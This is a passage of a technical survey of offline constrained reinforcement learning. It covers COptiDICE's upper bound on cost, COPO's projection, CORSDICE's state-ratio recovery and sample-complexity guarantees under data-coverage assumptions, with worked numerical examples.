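The machine that can run slowly or fast shows the size of the effect. Suppose running fast overheats it half the time, and both the recorded policy and the new one run the machine fast 40 per cent of the time when it is in its normal state. Every density ratio is then 1, and the estimated cost is 0.091.

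| $\epsilon$ | Cost bound | Bound without the flow condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.104 |
| 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| 0.1 | 0.161 | 0.243 |

With a limit of 0.1, the policy passes at $\epsilon=0.001$ and fails at $\epsilon=0.01$. For small $\epsilon$, the margin above the estimate grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so quadrupling $\epsilon$ about doubles the margin. The flow condition lowers the bound because it requires extra cooling records to come with extra overheating records.

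### Computing the bound during training

The maximisation has one unknown for every record, but duality reduces it to a minimisation over one number $\tau\ge0$ and one function of the state, $\chi$:

$$\min_{\tau\ge0,\,\chi}\;\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{w(s,a)\big(C(s,a)+\gamma\chi(s')-\chi(s)\big)+(1-\gamma)\chi(s_0)}{\tau}\right)\right]+\tau\epsilon.$$

Here $\tau$ is the multiplier of the KL limit and $\chi$ is the multiplier of the flow condition. The exponential gives each record's worst-case weight before the weights are scaled to sum to one. A large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small $\tau$ concentrates them on the records with the largest terms in the exponent.

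In the training loop, this minimum replaces the average of $wC$ in the update of $\lambda$. If the bound exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and every unit of recorded cost is penalized more heavily. The bound affects the policy only through $\lambda$, so it does not single out the state-action pairs whose costs are most uncertain.

Small batches weaken the safeguard. It takes the logarithm of an average, so using a batch instead of the full dataset introduces a bias, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Because the logarithm is concave, the batch estimate of the cost is too low on average. For example, if one record in 10,000 shows a serious accident, about 90 per cent of batches of 1,024 contain no such record. Lee and colleagues report that this batch size worked well in practice, but underestimating the cost can let the policy exceed the limit.

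### What carries over from CoinDICE

The bound is adapted from a method for evaluating fixed policies. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) estimates a confidence interval for a policy's value from data collected by unknown policies. It starts from the linear program for the policy's values and applies generalised empirical likelihood, which finds the range of answers consistent with small changes to the weights of the records. It then expresses each end of the interval as a minimax problem.

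For each reweighting, CoinDICE recalculates the density ratio of a fixed policy. COptiDICE instead keeps the ratio fixed, which removes the outer maximisation and makes the calculation fast enough to repeat during training. However, the worst case may then correspond to a slightly different policy. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the machine overheats in 58 per cent of fast runs in the worst case instead of 50, but it also runs fast 44 per cent of the time instead of 40.

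*CoinDICE* analyses asymptotic coverage and gives a finite-sample bound. According to Lee and colleagues, the coverage holds if $\epsilon=\xi/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $\xi$ is a quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (3.84 for 95 per cent coverage). They do not claim this guarantee for COptiDICE, and there is good reason to doubt that it would transfer, because COptiDICE chooses $w$ using the same records that supply the bound, so the selection effect remains.

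On the small random problems, Lee and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.1/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs. Each run has at most 50 steps, so $\epsilon$ is at most 5 divided by the number of transitions. This value is comparable to the 95 per cent setting when runs are long and much smaller when they are short. Any conversion to a confidence level is also rough, because successive transitions in a run are not independent. On the simulated robots, larger values of $\epsilon$ gave more conservative policies, as intended.

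### Costs that reweighting cannot find

Reweighting can only amplify recorded costs. If every recorded cost is zero, the bound is zero for any $\epsilon$, however dangerous the policy is. Methods such as CPQ address this case by raising the estimated cost of actions outside the data.

Misleading records cause a subtler version of the same failure. In the earlier one-state example, where the few records of action three don't show its cost, the KL penalty at $\alpha=0.25$ led to a true cost of 0.72 under a limit of 0.3. Suppose a cautious bound makes the program behave as if the limit were 0.2. The program then cuts its use of action two, whose cost is recorded correctly, from 30 to 20 per cent, but the true cost falls only to 0.68 because its use of action three rises from 41.9 to 47.9 per cent.

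### Tests on random decision problems

Lee and colleagues tested the bound on their 10,000 random CMDPs. Transitions and rewards worked as in the random problems that Kim and colleagues used later. In every state, one action had zero cost and the other three had random costs, so at least one policy was guaranteed to meet the cost limit of 0.1. They built policies that closed 90 per cent of the gap in reward between random choice and the best permitted policy, and tuned the policies' cost to 0.09 or 0.11.

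The COptiDICE paper compared two versions of its method, with and without the upper bound, against three alternatives. The first imitated the data, the second solved the unpenalised linear program on an estimated model, and the third, C-SPIBB, was a constrained version of a tabular method that sticks to the recorded policy where data are scarce.

With data from the 0.09 policy, C-SPIBB and COptiDICE without the upper bound both improved on the recorded reward, but neither reliably met the limit. COptiDICE with the bound satisfied the limit much more strictly and also earned more reward than C-SPIBB and the unpenalised program.

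With data from the 0.11 policy, only the full COptiDICE generally met the limit. Its reward fell when there were very few runs because a wide margin rules out many policies, but it was still higher than the unpenalised program's.

These results are averages over the 10,000 problems, so they show less about any single deployment. If a method's cost averaged 0.095 with a standard deviation of 0.02 between problems, and the costs were normally distributed, 40 per cent of its policies would have costs above 0.1.

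### Why unsafe data undo the benefit

The 0.09 and 0.11 cases differ because the divergence penalty pulls the policy towards the recorded one, whether or not the recorded one is safe. Suppose the penalty is strong enough for the program to copy the recorded policy unless the cost limit of 0.1 forces a change, and the cost estimate is 0.015 too low. A recorded policy with a real cost of 0.09 appears to cost 0.075, so the program copies it and the real cost stays within the limit. A recorded policy with a real cost of 0.11 appears to cost 0.095, so the program copies it too, and the real cost exceeds the limit.

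Increasing $\alpha$ does not help with the 0.11 data. If the estimate is accurate, the program moves the policy just far enough to reach the limit, leaving no margin. Only a stricter cost condition, such as the upper bound, moves it further.

Two further tests support this account. In the first, Lee and colleagues kept the data the same and varied the limit from 0.08 to 0.12. The methods without an upper bound failed most clearly at 0.08 and 0.09, where even the safer policy has no margin below the limit. In the second, they mixed the data, taking 80 per cent of the runs from one policy and 20 per cent from the other. There were more violations when most runs came from the 0.11 policy. The full COptiDICE complied with the limit more strictly in both tests.

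They also limited which actions the recorded policy could take. When the data contained only the cost-free action, the methods could only copy the recorded policy. With two or three actions per state, they found better policies, and COptiDICE still balanced reward against cost better than the other methods.

A practitioner can check the recorded policy's cost before training, because estimating it requires no reweighting. If that cost is above the limit, a large $\alpha$ does not prevent the learned policy from exceeding it. Removing unsafe runs lowers the cost of the data but may remove high-reward behaviour the program could have used in moderation.

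### Tests on simulated robots

The larger tests used four control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each step that broke a safety rule, such as a restriction on joint angles, had a cost of 1. The limit on average cost was 0.1 for the cart and the walker and 0.3 for the other two, so a humanoid could break its rule in up to 30 per cent of steps and still count as safe.

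No standard datasets existed, so Lee and colleagues trained constrained agents in the simulator and recorded runs from different stages of their training. They collected 1,000 runs for the cart and the walker and 5,000 for the others. The safe runs tended to earn little reward, and the unsafe runs earned more.

The first experiments, on all four tasks, used datasets in which 80 per cent of runs were safe. Imitation usually met the limit but earned very little. CRR, an offline method that ignores cost, earned much more but did not ensure that the cost stayed under the limit. With a cost critic and a multiplier added, CRR had a lower cost than imitation on three tasks but earned clearly less. COptiDICE without the upper bound often broke the limit. The full version met the limit more reliably than the other methods and earned significantly more than imitation.

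The experimenters also tested the walker, but no other task, on datasets with 50 and 20 per cent safe runs. As the share of safe runs fell, both reward and cost rose for every method. When most runs were unsafe, COptiDICE without the bound far exceeded the cost limit, as it had in the random problems, while the full version controlled cost better. Each result averaged only five training runs, so these tests give weaker evidence than the 10,000 random problems about how often a newly trained policy would stay under the limit.

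### Projecting a high-reward policy onto the limit

Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, separate the search for reward from the enforcement of the limit. Their method, COPO, first uses any offline algorithm to find a policy with high reward, ignoring cost. It estimates that policy's occupancy distribution $d^R$, then looks for the nearest policy that meets the limit:

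$$\min_\pi\;\alpha D(d^\pi,d^R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[C]\le b.$$

Here $b$ is the limit on average cost per step, and $D$ is a distance that the designer chooses. If the data come from a reward-optimal policy, COPO uses them directly as the reference.

COPO and COptiDICE differ most in their reference policy. COptiDICE stays near the recorded policy, which may be safe, while COPO stays near a policy selected for reward alone, which usually exceeds the cost limit if the limit matters at all. The nearest permitted policy is then exactly at the limit, as in the example of copying the 0.11 data, so COPO depends heavily on an accurate cost estimate or a valid upper bound on the cost.

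The projection can also fail because of the distance it uses. A machine that maximises reward always runs fast, so its occupancy distribution gives slow running zero probability. With KL or chi-square, any policy that sometimes runs slowly is infinitely far away, so the projection has no finite solution even though a safe policy exists. The Wasserstein distance stays finite when two distributions do not overlap, because it measures how far probability has to move between state-action pairs.

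COPO's cost function $Q_c$ takes both a state and an action, and training evaluates it at actions the new policy would choose. Like DualDICE, COPO is therefore exposed to errors from actions that aren't in the dataset. COptiDICE avoids this problem because its multipliers depend only on the state.

### COPO's finite-sample bound

Polosky and colleagues obtain a confidence bound by adapting the argument from CoinDICE to the projection with a Wasserstein distance. They take the worst value of the projection objective over all reweightings of the $n$ samples whose divergence from equal weights is at most $\xi/n$. This value bounds the sum of the policy's average cost and its distance from the reference. Since the distance cannot be negative, the same value also bounds the cost, though less tightly than a bound on cost alone.

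If $u_n$ is the computed bound, their guarantee for the real value $\rho$ is

$$P(\rho\le u_n+\kappa)\ge1-6\exp\!\left(c_1+2(D_{\text{VC}}-1)\log n-\frac{\xi}{18}\right),$$

$$\kappa=\frac{11M\xi}{6n}+\frac{2C_\ell M}{n}\left(1+2\sqrt{\frac{\xi}{9n}}\right).$$

$D_{\text{VC}}$ is the total VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of the three function classes in the calculation. $M$ bounds the size of the loss, $C_\ell$ bounds how quickly it changes, and $c_1$ depends on the function classes. The inequality holds for a stated number of samples, not just asymptotically.

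The margin $\kappa$ can be very large. The next table gives its first term at 95 per cent confidence, leaving out $c_1$.

| Total VC dimension | Samples | First term of $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | $0.56M$ |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | $0.008M$ |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $0.91M$ |

$M$ is at least as large as the largest cost, so if costs lie between 0 and 1, a margin of $0.91M$ makes the guarantee almost uninformative. Raising $\xi$ to reach the desired confidence also raises $u_n$. The guarantee is informative for simple functions and many samples, but for large neural networks it mainly shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more data.

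The proof of the inequality also requires a finite upper limit on the ratio between the new policy's occupancy and the reference occupancy. The new policy breaks this requirement if it takes an action that the reference never takes, even if the action is safe and the divergence is the Wasserstein distance. When the reference is an estimate, the inequality does not account for its error. The inequality also has no term for the number of policies that the search could have chosen, so it does not clearly cover the effect of selecting among them.

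### Evidence for COPO

The first experiment used a five-by-five grid in which the agent earned the most by walking anticlockwise around the outer edge. Entering the leftmost or rightmost column cost 1. The data came from a policy that moved at random for 1,000 runs of 250 steps. Polosky and colleagues compared COPO with BPLC, an earlier offline method by Le, Voloshin and Yue, over 100 trials for each budget. Both methods met every budget, according to the paper. The cost spread in the table is twice the standard error of the cost per step.

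| Budget | COPO reward | BPLC reward | COPO cost spread | BPLC cost spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.761 | 0.742 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.840 | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.866 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

COPO earned more at every budget, but the smallest spreads are weak evidence of safety. Of the 16 squares on the outer edge, ten are in a costly column, so the best route has an average cost of 0.625 per step. The agent can take that route without exceeding a budget of 0.7 or 0.8.

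The hardest case is a budget of 0.6, which the best route only just exceeds. COPO had the wider spread there. If the standard error is across the 100 trials, a spread of 0.070 implies a standard deviation of about 0.35. Costs between 0 and 0.6 could not vary that much, so some of the policies must have exceeded the budget even if the average did not.

In the second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot earned reward for distance and incurred a cost when it moved too fast. The data came from a policy trained only to maximize reward. COPO and a version of BPLC adapted to continuous actions reached similar rewards, but BPLC's final cost was 10.4 per cent higher than COPO's. Neither experiment compares COPO's confidence bounds with the policies' real costs, so they give stronger evidence for the projection than for the bounds.

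### Recovering the missing state ratio

An upper bound allows for limited data, but the estimate can also be wrong for a reason that more data would not fix. SemiDICE's policy ratio, for example, ignores how often the new policy reaches each state. Kim and colleagues add the missing part in CORSDICE. If $w(a|s)$ is the policy ratio and $w(s)$ compares the new policy's share of time in a state with the state's share of the data, then

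$$w(s,a)=w(s)\,w(a|s)$$

is the density ratio that a cost estimate needs.

The flow constraints determine $w(s)$. For every state $s'$,

$$w(s')d^D(s')=\gamma\sum_s P_\pi(s'|s)\,w(s)\,d^D(s)+(1-\gamma)p_0(s'),$$

where $d^D(s)$ is the state's share of the data and $P_\pi(s'|s)$ is the chance that the new policy, with action probabilities $w(a|s)\pi_D(a|s)$, moves from $s$ to $s'$.

Each state has one equation and one unknown, so the answer is unique. In the original machine example, the semi-gradient policy had an estimated cost of 0.167 and an actual cost of 0.231. Solving the equations gives state ratios of 0.923 for normal and 1.385 for hot. Multiplying the recorded cooling share of 0.167 by 1.385 gives the correct cost, 0.231. This exceeds the limit of 0.2, so $\lambda$ now rises instead of staying at zero.

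With many states, CORSDICE solves the equations by minimising an f-divergence between the new and recorded state distributions, with the equations as constraints. The divergence does not change the answer, since only one answer is possible, but it makes the problem convex and gives a formula for the ratio:

$$w(s)=\max\!\left(0,\,(f')^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\big[w(a|s)\big(\gamma\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\mu(s')]-\mu(s)\big)\big]\Big)\right).$$

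The function $\mu$ is a new multiplier for the flow constraints. The problem contains no reward or cost because it only concerns which states the policy visits.

Training from single transitions would again cause bias by putting a random quantity inside a curved function. The bias would be worse than before because the average covers actions as well as next states. Kim and colleagues therefore train another network, $A(s)$, by least squares to predict the quantity inside the outer brackets, and use its output when they update $\mu$. They prove that the exact solution for $\mu$ stays the same. Approximation errors can still leave some bias, but Kim and colleagues found that it was much smaller than with single samples.

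As it learns, CORSDICE repeats four steps, all of which use recorded actions. It updates the policy ratio for the reward $R-\lambda C$, recovers the state ratio, estimates the cost and adjusts $\lambda$.

### How accurate the recovered ratios are

To test the recovery, Kim and colleagues estimated the returns of SemiDICE policies on three simulated robots and compared them with the average discounted returns the policies achieved. The table gives the root mean square errors.

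| Robot | SemiDICE's policy ratio alone | With the state ratio recovered | DualDICE | IHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.62 | 20.70 | 58.08 | 78.61 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.58 | 26.44 | 162.81 | 57.92 |
| Walker2d | 111.63 | 9.20 | 20.53 | 90.01 |

IHOPE also adds a state ratio to a policy ratio, but it finds the state ratio by training two networks against each other. Recovery reduced SemiDICE's error by 77, 70 and 92 per cent, and it also lowered the error at each of the three penalty strengths tested. DualDICE did worse than the uncorrected policy ratio on HalfCheetah, which fits the concern about evaluating a network at actions outside the data. But the comparison is not entirely even, because DualDICE needs an extracted policy to evaluate, while the recovery method works directly from the ratios.

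The test measured returns, not costs. A robot earns reward in most states, so errors in individual state ratios can partly cancel. If costs arise in only a few rarely recorded states, the cost estimate depends on the ratios for those states alone. Those ratios could be inaccurate even if the average error for returns is low.

CORSDICE sets $\lambda$ from this point estimate rather than from an upper bound on the cost. It corrects the systematic error from using the wrong ratio, but still selects policies whose estimated costs are low by chance. The recovered ratio could be used directly in COptiDICE's bound, which accepts any density ratio, but CORSDICE does not do this.

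### Limits on total cost

Some violations come from the definition of cost rather than its estimate. The training methods mostly use discounted costs, whereas an operator may care about the total over a run. For a run of $H$ steps, Kim and colleagues convert a limit on the total into

$$C_\gamma=C_{\text{lim}}\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{H},$$

which assumes that the cost is the same at every step.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 and the limit on total cost is 20. The converted limit is 0.02 per unit of discounted time. A policy that incurs no cost for 500 steps and a cost of 1 at each later step has a total cost of 500, but its discounted cost is 0.0065, so it would meet the converted limit even if its discounted cost were estimated perfectly. COPO and the undiscounted version of COptiDICE limit the average cost per step instead, which gives late costs their full weight.

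## How much of the problem the data must cover

Reweighting cannot recover unrecorded costs, so any guarantee about a policy's real cost requires an assumption about the dataset. Theorems establish how much data is enough to find a nearly optimal policy, both for programs with a divergence penalty and for methods without one. They combine an assumption about the data with one about the functions the learner can represent.

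### Full and single-policy coverage

The coverage coefficient of a policy is its largest density ratio:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

The coverage ratio divides how often a policy visits a state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data. It is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data lack. Full coverage requires one finite bound on this ratio for every policy the learner might consider, while single-policy coverage requires a bound only for the best policy that the safety constraints permit. Theoretical papers call both conditions concentrability.

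For the machine that can run slowly or fast, with a cost limit of 0.2, the best permitted policy has occupancies of 0.4 for running slowly, 0.4 for running fast and 0.2 for cooling. The table gives this policy's coefficient and the largest coefficient of any policy.

| Recorded machine | Best permitted policy | Worst case over all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Runs fast 40% of the time | 1.2 | 2 |
| Runs fast 5% of the time | 8.2 | 13.7 |
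| Always runs slowly | infinite | infinite |
| Runs fast 40% of the time; overdrive exists but is never used | 1.2 | infinite |

The overdrive setting in the last row gives no reward and always incurs a cost of 1, so the best policy never uses it. A log that omits it can still satisfy single-policy coverage, but not full coverage. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Efficient*, call full coverage unacceptable for safe learning because the dataset would have to include every hazardous state-action pair that any dangerous policy visits.

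Some theorems replace the largest ratio with an average, $C_2(\pi)^2=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]$. This average is never larger than $C(\pi)$ and can be much smaller. If a policy spends 1 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 0.01 per cent of the data, its largest ratio is about 100, but $C_2^2$ can be as low as about 2. The average equals $1+2D$, where $D$ is the chi-square divergence, and it determines the effective sample size. A theorem that requires a bound on $C_2$ therefore assumes that the policy is close to the data in chi-square divergence, even if the algorithm has no divergence penalty.

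### Realizability

When there are many states, the learner searches a limited class of functions, such as those a given neural network can produce. Realizability means the class contains the true function. For the machine recorded at 40 per cent, the best policy's density ratios are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2. A class of functions that depend only on the state does not contain these ratios, because slow and fast running have different ratios in the same state.

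Older guarantees often need a stronger condition, Bellman completeness. For every function $g$ in a class of value functions, the class must also contain the target that one round of value learning would compute from $g$. A class containing only the true value function of one policy meets this condition for that policy, because the target computed from that function is the function itself. Adding another function generally breaks the condition unless the class also contains that function's target, the target of that target, and so on. Adding functions can therefore break Bellman completeness, although it never breaks realizability.

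A lower bound by Foster and colleagues, cited in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023), shows that efficient offline learning is not possible in general, even with full coverage and a class that contains the needed value functions (value realizability). Most of the results below avoid this obstacle by also requiring a class that contains the best policy's density ratio.

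### PRO-RL and the price of the penalty

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for the penalised program itself. Its algorithm, PRO-RL, solves the same program as OptiDICE, without cost limits. The guarantee requires that the data cover the penalised program's best policy and that the two function classes contain that program's density ratio $w^*_\alpha$ and state multiplier $\nu^*_\alpha$. Like the other theorems here, it assumes the recorded transitions are independent samples.

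The proof shows what the penalty contributes. Let $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ be the largest gap between the objective computed from $n$ records and the true objective, over all functions in the two classes. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The estimated ratio $\hat w$ then loses at most $2\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ of the true objective. Because the penalty makes the objective curve downwards in $w$, a small loss means that $\hat w$ is close to the right answer:

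$$\frac{\alpha M_f}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(\hat w-w^*_\alpha)^2\big]\le 2\epsilon_{\text{stat}}.$$

$M_f$ measures the curvature of $f$ and equals 1 for the chi-square penalty. The policy's reward loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the root mean square error of the ratio, so it shrinks as $n^{-1/4}\alpha^{-1/2}$. For a fixed $\alpha$, an error of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ records.

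That error is relative to the penalised program's best policy. An error of $\epsilon$ relative to the original problem's best policy requires the penalty to shrink too, with $\alpha$ proportional to $\epsilon$. Substituting this into the rate gives $\epsilon^{-6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times at a rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$.

The theorem also requires the slope of $f$ to stay bounded as the ratio $w$ falls to zero. The chi-square slope approaches $-1$, but the KL slope is $\log w$, which goes to minus infinity. The theorem as stated therefore covers neither KL nor COptiDICE's mixed function, which uses KL when $w$ is below one. Zhang and colleagues list COptiDICE as having no sample-size guarantee.

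### What goes wrong without curvature

To show why their proof needs the penalty, Zhan and colleagues construct a problem with three states. From state A, action L leads to B, which gives a reward of 1, and action R leads to C. In C, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the data contain no records from C, so the learner cannot identify the better action. Both L and R are optimal if the better action in C is known, but a learner with only these data should choose L.

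Suppose the value class contains only the true optimal value function, which is 1 in all three states, and the ratio class contains two functions. One puts its weight on L and B, which is the occupancy of a real policy. The other puts its weight on R and B, which violates the flow constraints because R never leads to B. The state multiplier is supposed to detect such violations, but the only multiplier in the value class gives B and C the same value. The two ratios therefore score equally, even with unlimited data, and the learner may choose R.

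With a penalty, the solution excludes R, just as it excluded fast running when the log contained no cooling, and the solution's multiplier gives C a lower value. Zhan and colleagues require the class to contain that multiplier, so the class can now distinguish the two ratios.

PRO-RL also has a guarantee at $\alpha=0$, with the faster rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$, but it needs much stronger coverage. The data must cover every state that any policy visits, and the best policy's visit frequency at each state must be at least a fixed fraction of the data's. The penalty therefore allows weaker coverage but requires more records.

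### Why cost limits brought back full coverage

Hong and colleagues prove a rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$ for problems with cost limits, without using a divergence penalty. Their primal-dual-critic algorithm, PDCA, repeatedly improves a policy for the current cost multiplier $\lambda$, then resets $\lambda$. For caution, it favors a reward critic that gives the policy's actions low values relative to the recorded actions, and a cost critic that gives them high costs, among functions that roughly fit the data. It tests how well each critic fits using a class of density ratios with a fixed upper bound.

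For a single cost, the number of records needed is on the order of

$$\frac{C_2^2\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi||\mathcal W|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varphi^2\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$, $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal W|$ are the numbers of value functions, policies and ratios in the classes, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The slack $\varphi$ is the margin by which some policy beats the cost limit, per unit of discounted time. For the machine with a limit of 0.2, always running slowly gives a slack of 0.2. A limit of 0.02 would multiply the bound by 100, and a limit of zero leaves no slack, so the theorem does not apply.

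The value class must contain the value functions of all candidate policies, and the data must cover all of those policies. Hong and colleagues trace the coverage requirement to the update of $\lambda$. Improving reward only requires comparing policies, but setting $\lambda$ requires knowing whether the current policy's cost is above or below the limit. If an early policy uses overdrive, the learner needs that policy's real cost but cannot get it from the log.

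PDCA returns a mixture that picks one of its policies at random and follows it for the whole run, so the guarantee applies to the average over that choice. If half of the policies have zero cost and half have a cost of 0.4, the mixture meets a limit of 0.2, but about half of the runs follow a policy with twice the allowed cost. The mixture's real cost may also exceed the limit by an amount of order $\epsilon$. Tightening the limit given to the algorithm by a similar amount removes this excess without changing the rate.

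### Three ways to keep single-policy coverage

Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, avoid full coverage by assuming more about the environment. In a linear MDP, the reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of features of each state-action pair. A policy's occupancy then reduces to its average features. The algorithm allows only averages of the form

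$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n c_k\,\phi(s_k,a_k),\qquad -B\le c_k\le B,$$

where $\phi(s_k,a_k)$ is the feature list of record $k$. The coefficients play the part of density ratios, although they can be negative. Because every permitted solution is a bounded combination of records, the same combination of recorded next states estimates where the policy goes. An earlier algorithm for the same setting, without cost limits, needed $\epsilon^{-4}$ records because it used fresh data in an inner loop. Limiting the solutions in this way removes the inner loop and brings the rate down to $\epsilon^{-2}$. The version with cost limits keeps both the loss of reward and the violation within $\epsilon$. Hong and Tewari can remove the violation by tightening the limits, if the data cover the features of two policies instead of one.

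Zhang and colleagues return to density ratios and cap them at a fixed $B_w$. Their problem is more general, since the objective and the cost can be convex functions of the occupancy. They solve the program on the empirical data but let the flow constraints fail by a total of $\zeta$ and the estimated cost exceed the limit by $\kappa$. Without these allowances, which shrink in proportion to $B_w/\sqrt n$, sampling error could exclude the best policy's true ratio. The proof also needs an auxiliary class of functions that can measure the flow error of every ratio in the main class, and it assumes that the learner knows the policy that collected the data.

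With enough iterations, the loss of reward and the excess cost are both of order $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$, so the number of records again grows as $\epsilon^{-2}$. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement on PDCA by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but that factor arises because Hong and colleagues measure total discounted reward, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure reward per unit of discounted time. When both are measured per unit of discounted time, the two papers' error bounds depend on $\gamma$ and $n$ in the same way.

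Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the cap is 2, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the classes are small enough that the logarithm in the bound is only 20. With a million records, the theorem bounds the excess cost by 7.6, which is uninformative because no policy's cost can exceed 1 on this scale. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 23 billion records. Like COPO's confidence bounds, the theorem shows how error shrinks with data but gives no usable safety margin for a dataset of ordinary size. The algorithm may still do far better than its bound.

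Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, make the policy one of the unknowns. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, keeps two copies of the occupancy, one for computing averages from the data and one for defining the policy. After substitution, the objective for a single cost is

$$\begin{aligned}&(1-\gamma)Q(s_0,\pi)+\lambda(1-\gamma)C_{\text{lim}}\\&+\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\big(R(s,a)-\lambda C(s,a)+\gamma Q(s',\pi)-Q(s,a)\big)\big],\end{aligned}$$

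where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions. The algorithm maximises over $w$ and $\pi$ and minimises over $Q$ and $\lambda$. It evaluates $Q$ at actions that the data may lack, but the minimisation works against inflated values there. For a pair with no records, $Q$ appears only with a plus sign, so the minimisation pushes it as low as the class allows, the reverse of the maximum in Q-learning.

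Ko and colleagues show that this objective can also have false solutions, like the choice of R in the three-state problem. They address this with a larger value class, which must contain the value functions of all candidate policies and certain combinations of their reward and cost values. In the three-state problem, such a class would include the value function of a policy that takes R and then the worthless action. That function gives C a value of zero, so it reveals the violated flow constraint without any penalty. With this class, a bounded ratio class that contains the best policy's ratio, and some slack in the limits, the error is of order $C^*/\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors, where $C^*$ bounds the best policy's coverage coefficient. The learner must know $C^*$ in advance.

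The next table compares the results. Ko and colleagues give PRO-RL's rate as $\epsilon^{-4}$, but Zhan and colleagues prove that rate only for the penalised problem.

| Method | Cost limits | Policies the data must cover | What the learner must be able to represent | Control of departure from the data | Records for error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, PRO-RL | No | Best policy | Ratio and state multiplier of the penalised solution | f-divergence penalty, bounded ratios | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
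| Zhan and colleagues, PRO-RL with $\alpha=0$ | No | All policies, with extra conditions on the best | Ratio and value function of the best policy | Bounded ratios | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Hong and colleagues, PDCA | Yes | All candidate policies | Best policy's ratio, all policies' values | Cautious critics, bounded ratios | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Hong and Tewari, linear MDPs | Yes | Best policy | Rewards and transitions linear in known features | Bounded combinations of recorded features | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
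| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Best policy | Best policy's ratio, an auxiliary function for every ratio | Bounded ratios, nearly exact flow | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Ko and colleagues, PDOCRL | Yes | Best policy | Best policy's ratio, all policies' values | Bounded ratios, minimisation over $Q$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

A divergence penalty is therefore one way to get a guarantee under single-policy coverage, but some methods in the table achieve faster rates without a penalty. Every method still limits how far its solution can depart from the data. The faster rates also depend on different assumptions, so they do not show that removing the penalty from COptiDICE would improve it.

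### Reading a policy off an estimated ratio

PRO-RL and the method of Zhang and colleagues produce a ratio and then convert it into a policy. This conversion is exact if the learner knows the policy that collected the data. COptiDICE uses weighted behaviour cloning for this step instead. Proposition 1 of Ko and colleagues shows that cloning can fail even when the ratio describes an optimal policy.

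The example has two states, $c$ and $r$, and two actions, 0 and 1. Each run lasts one step and starts in either state with equal probability. All four state-action pairs are equally common in the data. Only action 1 in state $r$ earns a reward, which is 1, so the choice in $c$ is irrelevant. The policy class contains just two policies:

| | Action 1 in $c$ | Action 1 in $r$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
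| Good policy | 7/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bad policy | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/14 |

Suppose that with $n$ records, the estimated ratios in $c$ are $2-1/n$ for action 0 and $1/n$ for action 1, and those in $r$ are 0 for action 0 and 2 for action 1. Exact conversion gives a policy that always takes action 1 in $r$, which is optimal, and nearly always takes action 0 in $c$, which does no harm.

Neither policy in the class does both. Cloning therefore has to choose between the bad policy, which fits the weights in $c$, and the good policy, which fits them in $r$. Each record of action 0 in $c$ favours the bad policy by almost exactly as much as each record of action 1 in $r$ favours the good one. With unlimited data the two sides nearly cancel, and the good policy wins by $\log 7/(2n)$. With a finite dataset, its lead in average score is

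$$\frac{\log 7}{n}\left[2(N_{r1}-N_{c0})+\frac{N_{c0}+N_{c1}}{n}\right],$$

where $N_{r1}$ is the number of records of action 1 in $r$, and so on. The last fraction is at most 1, so the bad policy wins whenever $N_{c0}$ exceeds $N_{r1}$ by even one record. If 100 records contain 26 of action 0 in $c$ and 24 of action 1 in $r$, cloning chooses the policy that earns a seventh as much.

Ko and colleagues prove that this failure happens with a probability of at least one quarter. The exact probability rises from 25 per cent with one record to 47 per cent with 100 and close to 50 per cent with 10,000. It rises because ties become rarer with more data, while the good policy's built-in advantage stays too small to matter.

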